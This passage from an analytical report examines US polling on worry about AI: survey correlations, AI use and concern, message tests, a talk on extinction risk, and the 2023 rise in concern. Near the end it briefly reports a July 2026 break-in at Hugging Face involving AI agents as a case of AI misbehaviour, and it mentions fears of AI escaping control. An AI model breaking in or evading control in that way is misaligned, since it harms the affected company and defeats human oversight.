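People who worried about one of the sixteen concerns tended to worry about the others, and the average correlation between two concerns was 0.48. Travis M. concludes that people have an overall level of concern about AI. Rethink Priorities' surveys support this, but asking sixteen rating questions in a row probably exaggerates the correlation, because some people tend to give high ratings whatever the question.

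Attitudes to risk may predict worry better than age or income does. Palm and colleagues asked how far people agreed, from 1 to 7, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI. Each step up the scale went with 0.22 points more concern. Between a person who strongly disagreed and one who strongly agreed, the expected difference was:

6 × 0.22 ≈ 1.3 points

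That is about five times the difference between women and men. But it's hard to say which attitude comes first. People may worry about AI because they are cautious in general, or they may want caution about AI because it already worries them.

### Does using AI reduce worry?

Palm and colleagues found that people who had used a tool such as ChatGPT were less concerned about AI and much more favourable to developing it further. Using AI may make people worry less, but people who fear AI may also avoid it, which would produce the same result even if using it changed nobody's mind.

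Americans' views of AI worsened as more of them used it and considered themselves knowledgeable about it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 per cent in Quinnipiac's polls, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points. In Gallup's surveys, the share who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 70 per cent in 2026, while opinions of AI grew worse.

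*As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts*, from the medical research advocacy group Research!America, tracks a survey question asked since 2020. People choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about its significant risks. The share choosing the risks grew from about 33 to 49 per cent by 2026, and the share who were unsure fell from about 16 to 9 per cent. The chart's title says that Americans are growing more concerned as they learn more, but the data show only that concern rose and uncertainty fell over the same years.

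It is quite possible for use to spread, for users to be calmer than other people, and for worry to rise all the same. Imagine that half of adults use AI in the first year, and that 40 per cent of users and 60 per cent of non-users are worried. A year later, some frightening news has added ten points to both groups, and 60 per cent of adults are users. The totals are:

Year 1: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 per cent

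Year 2: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 = 58 per cent

Comparisons within a single survey avoid this problem, but their results conflict. In March 2026, half of the people who told Quinnipiac that they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more excited, with 44 per cent very or somewhat excited, compared with 12 per cent of the second. People who follow AI closely seem to have stronger feelings of both kinds. But Clearer Thinking found no link between self-rated knowledge and average concern.

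Greater use and knowledge of AI haven't been enough to calm the public, but whether they have made anyone more or less worried is unknown. A researcher could find out by giving a chatbot to a random half of a group of non-users for some months, then comparing how worried the two halves are.

### Which messages move people

Campaigners have tested which dangers make people want to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 18 messages to 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, a respondent saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Each person therefore saw every message about three times:

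15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3

This method stops people from rating everything as important. Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The scores are relative, so some theme had to come last even if all six moved people. The test also measured what would make respondents sign a petition or contact a politician, which is different from what worries them. A person may find extinction frightening but see no point in signing a petition about it. Similarly, people in the same researchers' focus groups cared deeply about losing work but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

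Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's theme matters more than its wording, but this is hard to establish with only three messages per theme. A single message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality pulled down the average for mental health. Without it, the theme scored around zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A badly worded message about extinction could also have lowered the average for existential risk.

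### What a text or a talk can change

Critics of the AI industry often object to language that makes software sound human, such as saying a chatbot "thinks" or "hallucinates", partly because it may feed fears about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether it does. Between January and May 2026, they gave American volunteers seven or eight pages about either chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. Some volunteers read a version with human-like language, such as a reference to how the models "think and make the decisions they do". Others read a version that gave the same facts in plainer terms and referred instead to the mechanisms behind the models.

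The 718 people in these four groups answered questions about AI before and after reading. The wording made little or no difference to their views on AI's effect on society, on safety testing or on the replacement of workers. Hou and colleagues caution that years of exposure to such language could have an effect even if one session does not.

A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing can make it safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The factors favored a change by about 147,000 to 1 for views of AI's effect on society and 37 to 1 for confidence in safety testing.

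The result for society is more trustworthy than the one for safety testing, because people answered the same question before and after. The questions about safety testing changed, and part of the apparent shift may have occurred because the later ones were harder to answer optimistically. The data were inconclusive on whether people changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the main subject of such warnings, so a frightening text can apparently lower people's opinion of AI without clearly persuading them of its central claim.

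Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 for about 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered objections from a moderator and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people present gave before and after the event. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded.

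| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate (%) | Lowered it (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

The mean answer rose by about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 per cent, because it could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next, and those are 20 points apart.

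The newcomers' views changed most, which makes sense because the arguments were new to them. This also fits the previous year's finding that a short passage hardly changed the views of AI experts. There were only 15 newcomers, though, and all had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. People who had just heard a persuasive speaker may also have felt expected to give a higher number, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker and the moderator wrote the paper, and nobody polled the audience again a month later. The results show that arguments can raise worry in willing listeners, but they are little evidence of how people who would never have attended would respond.

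### ChatGPT and the jump of 2023

American worry about AI rose most between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and the summer of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT may have contributed, but its release alone had no visible effect, since concern in the December survey, taken after the release, was almost the same as in 2021. Worry rose in the following months, as millions of people tried chatbots and the news filled with stories about them.

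Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 13 points among the youngest adults, 14 among those aged 30 to 49, and 16 in both older groups. This fairly even rise suggests a cause that reached all ages. If personal use of chatbots had been the main cause, one would expect the largest rise among the young, who used them most. News coverage fits the pattern better because it also reaches people who have never opened a chatbot.

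That coverage included warnings from well-known scientists and executives, such as the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction at the end of May. The extinction statement came too late to have caused all of the rise, because Anthis and colleagues had already found more worry than in 2021 in a survey from April and May. We can't otherwise tell from timing how much of the rise came from the product and how much from the warnings about it, since both arrived in the same half-year.

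Between April 2025 and March 2026, Quinnipiac recorded a large rise in the share of people expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs. YouGov (2026) found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026, when the share was 63 per cent. If both pollsters measured the same shift in opinion, most of it happened in the spring and summer of 2025, earlier than the yearly surveys by Gallup and Pew suggest. However, the two pollsters asked different questions and used different kinds of sample.

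### Do incidents raise worry?

The best way to measure an incident's effect on public worry would be to ask the same question just before and just after it. None of the main trackers did this for the incidents of 2025. Pew and Gallup had finished their survey rounds before Grok's antisemitic messages in July and before the reports in late August about Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents blamed ChatGPT for his suicide.

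Search data suggest that the suicide reports attracted attention. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and an international summit on AI safety, and rose only when these reports appeared. They attribute the rise to how easily parents can imagine losing a child. However, searches show interest but don't necessarily show worry, since a student writing an essay on regulation might also search for the term. The reports also concerned harm to chatbot users, rather than AI systems acting against their developers' wishes.

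The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a clearer case of misbehaviour, and Quinnipiac happened to ask one question on both sides of it. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55 per cent in March and 53 per cent in September. Quinnipiac gave a margin of error of 3.3 points for March. If September's was similar, the margin for the change is:

√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 percentage points

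The true change could therefore be anywhere from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. This is evidence against a large effect on that question. But a break-in at a software company has little to do with most people's daily lives, so people could have become more afraid of AI escaping control without changing their answer. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would have been more suitable, but there are no results for it from before July.

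A small effect would be almost impossible to detect in such polls. Suppose one adult in five had heard of the break-in by September, and it turned one in ten of them from an optimist into a pessimist. The national figure would rise by:

0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points

Pew reported more negative views of AI in October 2026, but the break-in doesn't explain two of the sharpest changes, which concerned the environment and schooling. The warnings from company staff, the election campaign and disputes over data centres all happened in the same months.

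The closest thing to direct evidence is campaign research. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to rate a script in favour of AI safety rules. In the first round, at the end of July, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed like conjecture to them now seemed plausible.

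This is a believable account of how an incident might change minds, since an example is easier to picture than a forecast, but it is weak evidence that this incident did. Engagious was looking for an effective message, had no comparison group and doesn't report how many people took part. It also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. For example, it added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising. And if most participants hadn't heard of the break-in by August, the break-in can't yet have frightened much of the country.

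Researchers could test this properly at little cost. They could have a random half of a large probability sample read a plain account of the break-in and the other half read about an ordinary cyberattack by human criminals, then ask everyone about AI immediately and again some weeks later. Any difference between the two groups would be due to the AI agents' part in the story, and the second round would show whether it lasted.
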